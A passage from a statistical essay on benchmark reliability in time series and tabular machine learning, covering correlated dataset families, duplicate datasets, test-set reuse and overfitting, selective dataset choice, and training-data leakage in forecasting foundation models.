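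Now suppose the 15 datasets are five sources with three channels each, and that the channels of a source always win or lose together. The new method has then won on four of five sources. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of winning on at least four would be 6/32, so the two-sided p-value is 0.375. Even winning on all five sources would give $p = 0.0625$.

Real channels seldom agree so perfectly, but the demonstration of selective reporting by Dau and colleagues shows a hint of clustering. Their useless distance measure, which drops the first quarter of every series, won on five of the ten finger-bone datasets but on only 14 of the other 75. One family picked out after the fact is weak evidence, but the first quarter of a bone outline could plausibly be uninformative whichever bone it is.

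### The effective number of datasets

Most cases fall between complete independence and complete agreement. Let $d$ be the difference in accuracy between two methods on a dataset. Suppose that $d$ varies equally on every dataset, that each family has $m$ datasets (here $m$ is no longer the number of methods), and that the values of $d$ within a family have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean difference over $n$ datasets is then

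$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $d$. With independent datasets it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the variance equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives the effective number of datasets:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho = 0$, nothing is lost. If $\rho = 1$, only the number of families counts.

A recent benchmark gives suitable numbers. SMOTE is a method for data in which one class is rare. It adds artificial examples of the rare class, each at a random point on the line between a real example and one of its near neighbours. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, tested SMOTE and nine related methods on 110 datasets from 36 source families, an average of about three datasets per family. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 110 datasets are worth

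$$\frac{110}{1 + 2.06 \times 0.5} \approx 54$$

independent ones. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, not a measurement. The real families are also unlikely to be equal in size, and unequal sizes lower the effective number further.

$\rho$ describes the differences between methods, not their scores. Two channels of one recording may both be so easy that every method scores above 95% on them, while the small gap between two methods on one channel is unrelated to the gap on the other. High correlation between the scores would then not harm the comparison.

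For families of unequal sizes $m_k$, the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{n + \rho \sum_k m_k(m_k - 1)}$$

With the 19 UCR families above and $\rho = 0.5$, the archive's 128 datasets are worth about 77.

The loss matters most for results near the threshold. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared several classifiers on 108 UCR datasets, which come from 78 sources by the same grouping. H-InceptionTime, a hybrid version of the neural network InceptionTime, won on 51 datasets, tied on 21 and lost on 36. Its average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher, and the Wilcoxon test gave $p = 0.049$ before any correction for multiple comparisons. A correlation of only 0.05 within families would raise that to roughly 0.06, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.13. In the same comparison, MultiROCKET beat the older ROCKET with $p = 0.0023$, and this would still be about 0.02 with a correlation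 of 0.5. (These are rough figures, because they apply a formula for means to a test based on ranks.)

### What the SMOTE literature says about the correlation

The same review provides the best evidence on how far related datasets agree. Intharah and colleagues collected every dataset used in 73 papers on imbalanced data, which gave 1,756 entries. Merging different spellings of the same name reduced these to 775 datasets, and grouping numbered and split versions with their parent dataset left 491 source families.

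The most popular families each appear in about half of the 73 papers. Ecoli, a small dataset about bacterial proteins, appears under its own name in 29 papers, but its family appears in 42. The yeast family appears in 39 and the glass family in 35. Only 41 families account for half of all family uses.

These families grow because many SMOTE methods work on two classes at a time. Researchers take a dataset with several classes, choose one or more as the rare class, and merge or drop the rest, and each choice makes another dataset. Two of the yeast datasets have the same 51 rare examples and differ only in which classes make up the majority. One paper in the collection also built 48 two-class time series tasks from seven UCR datasets.

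Intharah and colleagues then checked whether related datasets give related results. They found 11 papers that compared a new method with SMOTE on several versions of the same source (a family), with 282 comparisons in all. The size of the new method's margin clustered by family, but whether it won did not. They ranked the margins within each paper on a scale from 0 to 1, and two datasets from one family were on average 0.29 apart. When they shuffled the family labels within each paper, the average distance was 0.34, and an average as low as 0.29 was rare ($p = 0.002$).

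This supports both sides. One argument for counting every dataset is that wins did not cluster, so the example of channels that always win or lose together is much too pessimistic for these data. Related datasets can also differ widely. Among 14 versions of yeast, the larger class is 2.5 to 41 times the size of the smaller, and the share of rare examples in difficult positions ranges from 29% to 86%. The argument against counting every dataset is that the margins did cluster, and the Wilcoxon test uses margins as well as wins.

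The size of the effect gives a rough estimate of $\rho$. If correlation shrinks the typical distance between two margins in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, as it does for normally distributed values, then a fall from 0.34 to 0.29 implies a $\rho$ of about 0.27. The 110 datasets in the SMOTE benchmark would then provide as much evidence as about 70 independent datasets, not 54.

This figure is tentative. Intharah and colleagues call their test exploratory, and it covers only 11 papers. The lack of clustering in wins also offers only limited reassurance, because new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the decided comparisons across the whole literature, leaving few losses that could cluster in particular families. Different class splits of a table may also be less alike than two Freezer datasets with the same test set. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for the UCR families, although published accuracies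 on the archive would be enough to estimate it.

### Duplicates and derived versions in tabular repositories

When researchers split ecoli and yeast, the resulting datasets keep the original names, but other datasets cut from one source have names that don't show the connection. One paper in the SMOTE review tested its method on 20 datasets, including Satimage with 6,435 cases and Statlandsat with 4,435. Statlandsat is the training file of Satimage, so the paper counted each of its cases twice.

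The same name can also refer to different data. Intharah and colleagues found 192 datasets for which at least two papers reported a size, and 90 of these had more than one reported size. Thyroid has 7,200 cases in five papers and 720 in four. Some sizes differ because a paper used a subsample and said so, but a reader who relies on the name alone may compare scores from different tasks.

OpenML's version system adds to the confusion. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) explain that a new "version" on OpenML is a later upload under the same name. It may be a correction, a processed copy or something else, and the platform does not separate raw data from processed data. They blame this system for a mistake in a widely used 2022 benchmark, which used processed copies of several datasets instead of the originals.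 They recommend that OpenML store each raw dataset once and link every processed version to it. A program could then also find most source families automatically. Time series archives need explicit links too, since the enlarged UEA archive distributes its 133 problems in 147 releases.

Some benchmark makers solve the problem by including each dataset only once. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks for *TabArena* and kept 51. Their first requirement was that each dataset and its prediction task be unique within the benchmark. They also required, among other things, a real prediction problem, between 500 and 250,000 training cases, a suitable licence, and data for which a random split is appropriate. The last rule excludes data with several cases from one person. A program could find duplicates and check sizes, but people had to judge the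 other criteria dataset by dataset.

Most of the rules have nothing to do with duplication, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how many candidates were duplicates. But Erickson and colleagues do show how much the earlier benchmarks overlap by listing how many datasets they kept from each: 39 of 300 from the largest, 13 of 196 from another, and none of the eight from the smallest. The counts for all the benchmarks add up to 145, but there are only 51 distinct datasets, so each appeared in almost three of the earlier benchmarks on average. When the same method does best on two of those benchmarks, the two results may rest partly on the same datasets. The shared datasets may not match exactly, since Erickson and colleagues often found versions with the same name and source but different features or even a different target to predict.

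### Counting sources in the analysis

Researchers who want to keep all the datasets can give each source equal weight. They compute the difference between two methods on every dataset, average the differences within each family, and run the Wilcoxon test on the averages. For the UCR archive, the test then uses 91 values instead of 128. The table shows the effective number of datasets under each approach, again assuming that the differences vary equally on every dataset.

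| Correlation within families | One vote per dataset | One vote per source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 97 |
| 1 | 55 | 91 |

Averaging the results within each family wastes some evidence if its datasets are unrelated. When their correlation is above about 0.2, averaging gives the more precise comparison, because the ten finger-bone datasets no longer dominate. The correlation estimated from the SMOTE papers is slightly higher than that. Averaging also makes the test more trustworthy, whatever the correlation, because the 91 family values are much closer to independent than the 128 dataset values.

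Averaging results across a family of datasets hides the differences within it, and sometimes the datasets were made to measure those differences. The small Freezer training set is meant to show which methods cope with little data, so a paper should report both Freezer results before averaging them.

Another approach still weights every dataset equally but corrects the uncertainty estimate. The researcher draws 91 sources at random with replacement, includes all the datasets from each source drawn, computes the mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval that accounts for related datasets. The method is reliable only with a fair number of sources, and five would be far too few.

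Intharah and colleagues used this resampling method on whole papers instead of whole sources. New methods won 79.0% of 1,395 decided comparisons with SMOTE. If all the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 77% to 81%. Resampling whole papers gave an interval of 73.3% to 84.5%, about as wide as 200 independent comparisons would give.

Keeping one dataset per family, as TabArena does, is simpler. But it discards results, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the scores can keep the favourable datasets. It also conflicts with Dau and colleagues' request that authors test on the whole UCR archive or explain why they did not.

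The easiest remedy is to report the number of source families beside the number of datasets, as Intharah and colleagues recommend. Also publishing the list of families lets readers redo the test with different groupings, for example with the 80 UCR sources that remain after applying the looser links instead of 91.

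## Many papers tested on the same archive

Adaptive overfitting can happen without copied cases or shared sources. It happens because researchers keep the methods that score well on the test set, and some of those methods scored well only by chance.

### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose $k$ methods all have the same true accuracy $a$, and a researcher scores them on the same $n$ test cases and reports the best result. Each score differs from $a$ by chance, and the best one probably had a chance error in its favour. The expected excess is roughly

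$$c_k\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The last factor is the standard error of a single score. The factor $c_k$ is the expected largest value among $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the chance errors of two methods on the same test set. If a test set has many easy cases by chance, every method scores too high, but this shared error doesn't affect which one scores highest. Only the part of the error that differs between methods can affect that, and the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ reduces the standard error to that part.

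With 1,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.95 points. The table gives the expected excess in percentage points.

| Methods tried | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of methods. Going from 100 methods to 1,000 adds less than a point, while cutting the test set from 1,000 cases to 100 would roughly triple every entry.

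Averaging over many datasets reduces the excess. If the chance errors on different datasets are independent, the average score over 100 datasets of this size has a tenth of the standard error of a score on one, so the best average among 100 independent methods would be only 0.24 points too high.

Reporting only a few of the datasets can make one of two equally good methods look better. If the two methods' errors are correlated at 0.8, their scores typically differ by about 0.6 points on any one dataset, and the average difference over all 100 datasets is close to zero. But on the four datasets that favour the first method most, it leads by about 1.3 points on average.

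### What an adaptive researcher could do

The formula assumes that the researcher chose the $k$ methods before seeing any scores. In practice each new method builds on the ones that scored well, which can inflate scores further. For example, if 100 sets of answers to 1,000 test cases with two equally common labels are made by tossing coins, the best set will score about 54%. Reversing every set that scored below 50% makes each set right on slightly more than half of the cases. A majority vote of these sets then scores about 60% on this test set, although its accuracy on new cases is still 50%.

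*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of reusing a test set of $n$ examples. If $k$ models are chosen independently of the test set, the largest error in their measured accuracy is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. An adaptive strategy that selectively combines models based on their test scores can produce a bias of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$. If researchers worked this way, a popular test set would soon be useless for measuring accuracy.

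### New test sets for old benchmarks

The direct check is to collect new test cases and score the old models on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the source of the new CIFAR-10 test set described earlier, also introduced a new test set for ImageNet. The researchers repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals, paid online workers to check them against the class names, and kept 10,000.

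Accuracy fell on both benchmarks, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But a fall alone is not evidence of adaptive overfitting. Let $T$ and $T'$ be a model's scores on the old and new test sets, and $a$ and $a'$ its true accuracies on the two populations of images. Then

$$T - T' = (T - a) + (a - a') + (a' - T')$$

The first term is the adaptivity gap, the second reflects any difference in difficulty, and the third is the new test set's sampling error, which is about a point at most. The first two terms can't be separated using one model's scores, so the researchers compared many models. Later models were developed after more years of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should lose more than early models on new images, and the record-holders' lead over other models should shrink.

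Models that scored higher on the original test sets lost less accuracy on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early convolutional network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. A straight line fits the results well, with each point gained on the old test set corresponding to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. The ImageNet leader dropped to third place, but by a margin too small to mean much.

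The slopes make progress look a little better than it was, because scores on the old CIFAR-10 test set were already close to 100%. Between those two networks, the error rate fell by a factor of about seven on the old images and five on the new ones. The paper also fits the scores on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the accuracies it lists give a slope of about 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and slightly less for ImageNet. So later models gained about as much on new images as on old ones, which is still strong evidence that the progress was not just overfitting.

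The new images were probably harder. The researchers built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using pictures that a larger share of workers had accepted. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the first new test set, 3.2 points below on the second and 2.1 points above on the third. All three contain correctly labelled pictures from the same source, so a change in the filtering can account for the whole drop. The comparison cannot rule out an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model, but such a gap would not change the rankings.

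### Kaggle competitions

Machine learning competitions offer a cleaner test, because the organisers can split one test set in two at random. On Kaggle, contestants submit predictions for every test case and see their score on the public part after each submission. Scores on the private part determine the winner and stay hidden until the end. Both parts normally come from the same population, so a gap between the public and private scores isn't due to one part being harder.

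*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal. The exception was a robot competition whose organisers confirmed that the public and private test data were not comparable random samples.

They also looked for overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, where it should be worst. In one of the four largest competitions, these submissions scored about a point higher on the public part than on the private part, and in another they scored about a point lower. Gaps larger than chance would produce were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as they would be if adaptation were the cause. But these test sets are so large that even tiny gaps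 are statistically significant, and the typical effect was under one percentage point.

Two other competitions had large gaps among the top submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings but from only seven people. Many time series datasets are more like these two than like the competitions with hundreds of thousands of test cases.

### Why reuse did so little harm

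Mania and colleagues suggest that the models were too similar to overfit badly. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on an image. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models had the same accuracies but unrelated errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. With that correlation and 50,000 test images, the formula above gives an excess of only about 0.3 points for the best of 66 equally good models.

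Large test sets help even without similarity between models' predictions. Mania and colleagues calculated that if a researcher scored about 257,000 models of typical accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, there would be a 95% probability that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account roughly quadruples that number. Both figures assume the models are chosen without regard to the test scores, so they don't apply when researchers use earlier scores to choose later models.

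Researchers may also not behave like the coin-tosser, who needs the exact score of every failed attempt. Blum and Hardt, whose work both groups discuss, pointed out that people mostly notice whether a method beat the previous record and ignore those that didn't. Researchers who ignore failed attempts extract much less information from the test set. The evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet doesn't favour either explanation, and both could be true.

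### Small test sets in time series classification

Time series archives lack one of these protections because many of their test sets are small. Reusing fifteen test cases is a different problem from reusing a thousand. In the enlarged UEA archive, 60 of the 133 test sets have 200 cases or fewer, and the smallest has four.

AtrialFibrillation, a heart-signal dataset with three classes, has 15 test cases. Middlehurst and colleagues list the published accuracies of six methods on it, which correspond to between two and six correct answers. Guessing would get five right on average. One more correct answer raises a method's accuracy on this dataset by 6.7 points and its average over the 25 datasets in that comparison by 0.27 points, about the size of the improvements some papers report.

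Another dataset, SelfRegulationSCP2, is close to a blank control. It contains brain recordings with two classes and 180 test cases. When the creators of the UEA archive first released it, they warned that this data might hold no useful information, and their best accuracy was 54.5%. Of the six methods in the later comparison, HIVE-COTE 2.0 scored exactly 50%, and the other five scored between 55% and 58.3%. If the true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 3.7 points, and the best of ten independent attempts would score about 56%. The published figures are therefore roughly what we would expect if each paper had reported the best of ten or twenty runs. A weak but real signal would also produce them, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without the full record of runs.

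Dau and colleagues say that selection based on test results can be explicit, as when a researcher stops training at the point where test accuracy peaks, or implicit, as when someone who has seen the results picks a default setting that suits them. They think only publishing all the code can deal with the explicit kind.

### How papers use the UEA archive

Middlehurst and colleagues found that the number of peer-reviewed papers testing a new classification algorithm on the UEA archive rose from three in 2019 to 39 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. The average paper in 2025 used 19 of the 30 datasets, and at least one used only four. Papers on models meant as a backbone for many tasks often use the same ten datasets. Fewer than half of the 155 papers clearly provided code.

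For a rough sense of scale, suppose 54 equally good algorithms each had a true accuracy of 80% on 19 datasets with 200 test cases each, and their errors had a correlation of 0.8. The highest average accuracy among them would be about 0.7 percentage points too high. That could easily be enough to set a new record, though it would be too small to look like a breakthrough.

The comparisons within each paper add to this. Twenty-five of the papers compared more algorithms than they had datasets. If the tests are independent, a new method tested against ten others at the usual 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false difference, even before allowing for related datasets. Corrections for multiple tests reduce this risk, but with few datasets they leave little power to find real differences.

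Among the six methods with published results on the same 25 datasets, ConvTran, a recent neural network, has the best average rank. HIVE-COTE 2.0, which is several years old, has the best score on the most datasets. The difference between the two is not significant under the Wilcoxon test, but a comparison on 25 datasets could easily miss a small improvement. Middlehurst and colleagues conclude that the old archive may be too small to detect progress reliably.

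In their own experiments, they ran 17 classifiers on the enlarged archive. HIVE-COTE 2.0, the older method, ranked first on the 74 datasets that all 17 completed, though not significantly ahead of several others. At least 44 of those datasets were not among the original 30, so its lead is unlikely to come from years of selection on the old test sets. The experiment did not include ConvTran or most other recent networks, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

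### Choosing the datasets

An author can also make a method rank first by choosing the datasets. The published scores of the six methods show how easy this is. For each method, the table lists four datasets, out of the 25, on which it has the highest average accuracy of the six.

| Method | Four datasets | Its average | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | EthanolConcentration, PEMS-SF, Handwriting, ERing | 82.7% | 68.2% |
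| ConvTran | Heartbeat, NATOPS, PhonemeSpectra, SelfRegulationSCP1 | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| TimesNet | HandMovementDirection, FaceDetection, MotorImagery, StandWalkJump | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| LiteMVTime | StandWalkJump, LSST, PenDigits, BasicMotions | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| ShapeNet | DuckDuckGeese, FingerMovements, AtrialFibrillation, MotorImagery | 57.9% | 53.5% |
| TapNet | MotorImagery, NATOPS, PenDigits, BasicMotions | 87.7% | 87.3% |

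Even TapNet can look best on some selections of datasets, although it doesn't beat all the others on any of the 25. None of these selections would look strange in a paper, since each mixes different kinds of data and an author short of computing time could defend any of them.

The UCR archive's curators once tried to prevent selective testing. From about 2006 to 2011, anyone who wanted the data had to pledge informally to test on all of it. Some people then used only part of it, and Dau and colleagues suspect that a few left out the citation to avoid drawing attention to the broken promise. They add that a partial selection is not evidence of bad faith. Some authors give a good reason, such as a method too slow for large datasets. But a reader cannot tell an innocent selection from one chosen to make a method look good unless the authors picked the datasets before seeing any results and said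 so.

### Long-term forecasting

Research on long-term forecasting concentrates on even fewer datasets. A paper typically reports the mean squared error of forecasts for the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 time steps on each of a handful of standard datasets. TSLib, a widely used benchmark, has nine datasets for this task. Four of them are the closely related ETT sets, which contain measurements from electricity transformers.

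New models seem to beat earlier ones in nearly every comparison on these datasets. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) collected the win rates reported for several of them in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. The PatchTST paper reported that its model had the lowest squared error in 87.5% of comparisons. The TimeMixer paper reported 81% or 94% for its model, depending on the tuning, and the TimeXer paper reported 86%. These claims need not contradict each other, since each model might have been better than those before it.

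To find out, Brigato and colleagues tuned these three models and two others, iTransformer and DLinear, in the same way on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3. By squared error, the average ranks ran from 2.93 to 3.21, with DLinear, a very simple model from 2022, narrowly last.

They then showed how small decisions could crown a winner:

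- Across all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an average error of 0.57, well ahead of the next model's 0.71. Without one dataset of brain signals, MotorImagery, its lead shrank to 0.48 against 0.49.
- On six common datasets, leaving out one of the four forecast lengths gave three different winners. TimeXer won if the omitted length was 96 or 192, DLinear if it was 336, and iTransformer if it was 720.
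- On one weather forecasting task, earlier papers gave DLinear an error of about 0.196 with shared default settings. Careful tuning brought it down to 0.168, a bigger improvement than many new models claim over their rivals.

A fourth example is less clear-cut. The iTransformer paper reported wins in 33.3% of individual comparisons, and in 71.4% after averaging over forecast lengths and over the four ETT datasets. Brigato and colleagues count this among the choices that favoured the new model. But averaging related datasets is sound practice, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the concern is whether the iTransformer team chose it before they knew the results.

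Brigato and colleagues also built a sixth model, iPatch, which had the best average rank. There was no significant difference among the six models in a Friedman test ($p = 0.95$), but the test would not detect moderate differences. With six models and 14 datasets, two models differ significantly under the critical-difference rule only if their average ranks are at least about two places apart.

They do claim one real improvement, that iPatch beats iTransformer, the model it is based on. iPatch won on 11 of 14 datasets, and they report $p = 0.05$. The exact two-sided value is 0.057, and this was one of 15 pairwise comparisons in their table. If they planned this comparison from the start, the result is weak evidence of an improvement. Otherwise, the best of 15 comparisons might look about this good by chance.

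The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), widened the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks and came to the same conclusion. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as stuck in a cycle in which researchers claim record results for each new design and simple models often match them.

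Brigato and colleagues showed that the claimed wins were fragile, but uneven tuning and a convenient selection of datasets can explain that without any overfitting to the test cases. They did not collect new data from the same sources, as the image researchers did, so none of this measures adaptive overfitting.

### Luck, selection and narrow gains

A reported gain may fail to carry over to other data for one of three reasons, each requiring a different check. If the method overfitted to the test cases, it will lose its advantage on new cases from the same source. If the authors reported selectively, the advantage may survive on new cases but will disappear on the datasets they left out. If the gain is real but narrow, it will hold up on new cases and similar datasets but fail on other kinds of data.

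Among the results of the six published classifiers, one lead is probably luck and another is probably a narrow gain. On StandWalkJump, LiteMVTime got 10 of 15 cases right and HIVE-COTE 2.0 got 7, a difference that could easily vanish with another 15 cases. On EthanolConcentration, which consists of whisky spectra, HIVE-COTE 2.0 scored 77% on 263 cases, while four of the other five methods scored between 31% and 36%. Chance cannot explain a gap of 40 points. HIVE-COTE 2.0 is much better suited to this problem, which would matter to anyone testing whisky, but the result is little evidence of how well it would classify heartbeats or gestures.

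A method that beats a baseline on only some kinds of data is useful only to people who can tell in advance that their data are the right kind. To check whether they can, Dau and colleagues recommend estimating the gain on each dataset by cross-validation on the training set alone, then plotting it against the gain on the test set. If the two agree, users can tell from their own training data whether to switch methods. Otherwise, even real gains on particular datasets are of no practical help.

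Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, suspect that much recent progress in long-term forecasting is narrow in this sense. They give the example of three methods from 2025 whose squared errors on one task are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312, and ask what has improved when an error falls by 0.003. They suggest that models may be adapting to the quirks of a few datasets, and to a score that rewards following every fluctuation when a planner might care more about the trend. They did not test this explanation. The near-equal ranks in Brigato and colleagues' experiments are consistent with it, but equally consistent with noise.

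A real gain can also mislead when researchers credit it to the wrong part of their method. Dau and colleagues believe this has happened in a fair share of the several hundred papers that beat the UCR baselines. Their example is the wavelet transform, which describes a series at several levels of detail. Many researchers reported that wavelets improved classification and attributed the improvement to the use of several levels.

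Dau and colleagues suspected that wavelets helped merely by smoothing out noise. On CBF, an artificial dataset, the one-nearest-neighbour rule had an error rate of 14.8% on the raw series and 5% after a wavelet transform with 32 coefficients. Replacing each series with 32 local averages, which involves only one level of detail, also gave 5%, and the two methods are mathematically equivalent in this setting. Ordinary smoothing gave 5.5%, and applying wavelets to the smoothed series did not help further. A new test set would have confirmed the improvement without revealing its cause. One group that had recommended wavelets later checked and found them not significantly better than simple smoothing.

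## Forecasting models pretrained on the archives that test them

A traditional forecasting model learns from the past of the series it forecasts, so researchers can test it fairly by fitting it to the earlier part of each series and scoring it on the later part. This split is not enough for time series foundation models, which are pretrained on other data and forecast new series without further fitting. This is called *zero-shot* forecasting. A zero-shot score is meant to show how a model handles data it was not trained on, so its meaning depends on the pretraining collection as well as on the benchmark's split.

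The pretraining collection and the benchmark often come from the same public archives. The Monash archive appeared in 2021 as a way to test forecasting methods, but *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) described it as the most popular source of data for building foundation models. Leakage can happen without anyone cheating, when one team downloads every public series it can find and another team later tests the resulting model on one of those series.

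### What 22 models were trained on

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 foundation models published at major machine learning venues up to January 2026, the date of its latest additions. It identified 401 datasets and recorded whether each model's developers had used them for pretraining, split them by time for fitting and testing, or kept them only for zero-shot tests. Only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, had never been used to train any of the models.

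Australian Electricity Demand, from the Monash archive, has been used in all three ways. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on it, Moirai was pretrained on the earlier part and tested on the later part, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. The five models' scores on this dataset are therefore not directly comparable.

The 6% figure applies to a comparison of all 22 models at once. Comparing two models requires only datasets that neither has trained on, and there can be many of those. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, labelled 137 datasets according to the documented training sources of six models. Amazon's Chronos had trained on 19 of them and Google's TimesFM 2.0 on 12, so at least 106 were new to both. Adding the first version of Salesforce's Moirai would leave at most five, because it had trained on the other 132. (The 137 datasets include a pretraining corpus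 derived from Moirai's own, so this doesn't mean that 96% of an ordinary benchmark is contaminated.)

All of these counts rely on what developers wrote down, which Meyer and colleagues had to gather from papers, appendices and sometimes source code. They noticed that TimesFM's developers appear to have pretrained it on an hourly traffic dataset that was also in the Monash benchmark they reported results on.

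### One dataset under several names

The UCI dataset ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014 records the electricity use of 370 clients. It is called Electricity in the Monash archive and in the collection that accompanied the forecasting network Autoformer, and ECL in the collection for Informer, an earlier network. Searching a list of training data for one of these names will miss the dataset if it is listed under another. Meyer and colleagues describe a peer-reviewed paper that compared several foundation models on Electricity, although all of them had been pretrained on it.

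Comparing values is safer than comparing names, but simple matching can still miss duplicates. Monash has another dataset called Elecdemand, a single series with a year of half-hourly readings taken from Australian Electricity Demand and divided by 1,000, so none of its stored values would match the original. Different datasets can also look like duplicates. Monash and GluonTS, a forecasting software library, both offer a dataset of 2015 ride-share trips and cite the same source, but one contains Lyft trips and the other Uber trips.

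The Solar data went through more steps. The original provider published solar power data for all US states. The makers of LSTNet, another forecasting network, extracted the Alabama series, and the GIFT-Eval benchmark took its solar data from them. The versions now in use differ in coverage and time step:

| Collection | Region | Time step | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos training data | All US states | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pretraining Chronos |
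| Monash archive | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pretraining Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixer |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Testing |

A ten-minute series made from five-minute readings carries much of the same information, but a search for identical rows would not connect the two. The developers of two later models, TiRex and Toto, left the solar data out of pretraining as a precaution, and the TiRex team noted how hard it was to verify whether the versions were the same. Sundial's developers reported removing all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but did not list what they had removed.

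Test scores are a poor guide to whether a model has seen the data. On GIFT-Eval's ten-minute solar series, the largest Chronos ranked first of 21 models for short forecasts but only twelfth for medium and long ones. Aksu and colleagues attribute Chronos's general decline at longer horizons to its forecasting one step at a time, which lets errors accumulate. Training on overlapping data evidently does not guarantee a good score. A low error does not prove exposure either. Li and colleagues point out that a smooth series with a strong seasonal pattern is easy to forecast without having seen it.

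### Moirai with and without the benchmark's data

The best-known measurement of direct leakage comes from the GIFT-Eval team, some of whom had also built Moirai. Their benchmark has 23 test datasets and a separate pretraining corpus that excludes them. The team pretrained new Moirai models in three sizes on this corpus, then compared them with the original Moirai models, whose corpus had included nine of the benchmark's combinations of dataset and time step.

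The scores below are based on the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a model's whole predicted distribution lies from what happened. Aksu and colleagues divided it by the score of the naive rule that repeats the previous cycle, so a score of 1 matches the rule and lower is better. All three datasets record road traffic. Each cell gives the original model's score, then the new model's. Only the original model had trained on the dataset.

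| Dataset | Model size | Short forecast | Medium forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle, 5 minutes | Small | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| | Base | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.57 |
| | Large | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.31 / 0.65 | 0.36 / 0.59 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | Small | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.33 |
| | Base | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
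| | Large | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.45 |
| SZ Taxi, 15 minutes | Small | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| | Base | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.46 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| | Large | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.38 |

(The table omits hourly Loop Seattle because the paper's figures for its medium and long forecasts repeat those for M_DENSE, apparently through a copying error.)

Having trained on the data reduced the error by anywhere from nothing to more than half. The reduction was largest for the base and large models on Loop Seattle. The small model gained little on any dataset, and on SZ Taxi only one of the nine comparisons shows a clear difference. The benefit was also more consistent for medium and long forecasts than for short ones. All nine overlapping combinations include short forecasts, giving 27 comparisons across the three model sizes. The original models did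 better in 11 of these, worse in 9 and tied in 7, with an average score of 0.48 against 0.50. For the medium and long forecasts in the table, they did better in 14 of 18 comparisons and worse in one.

Measuring error in the same experiment as a percentage of the naive rule's error, Meyer and colleagues reported that leakage lowered it by an average of 8 points for short forecasts, 15 for medium and 29 for long. These averages make the effect look more general than it was. They leave out the five combinations that have only short forecasts, on which the two versions did about equally well. More than half of the 29 points comes from two entries for the large model, its long forecast on M_DENSE and one of the apparently copied figures.

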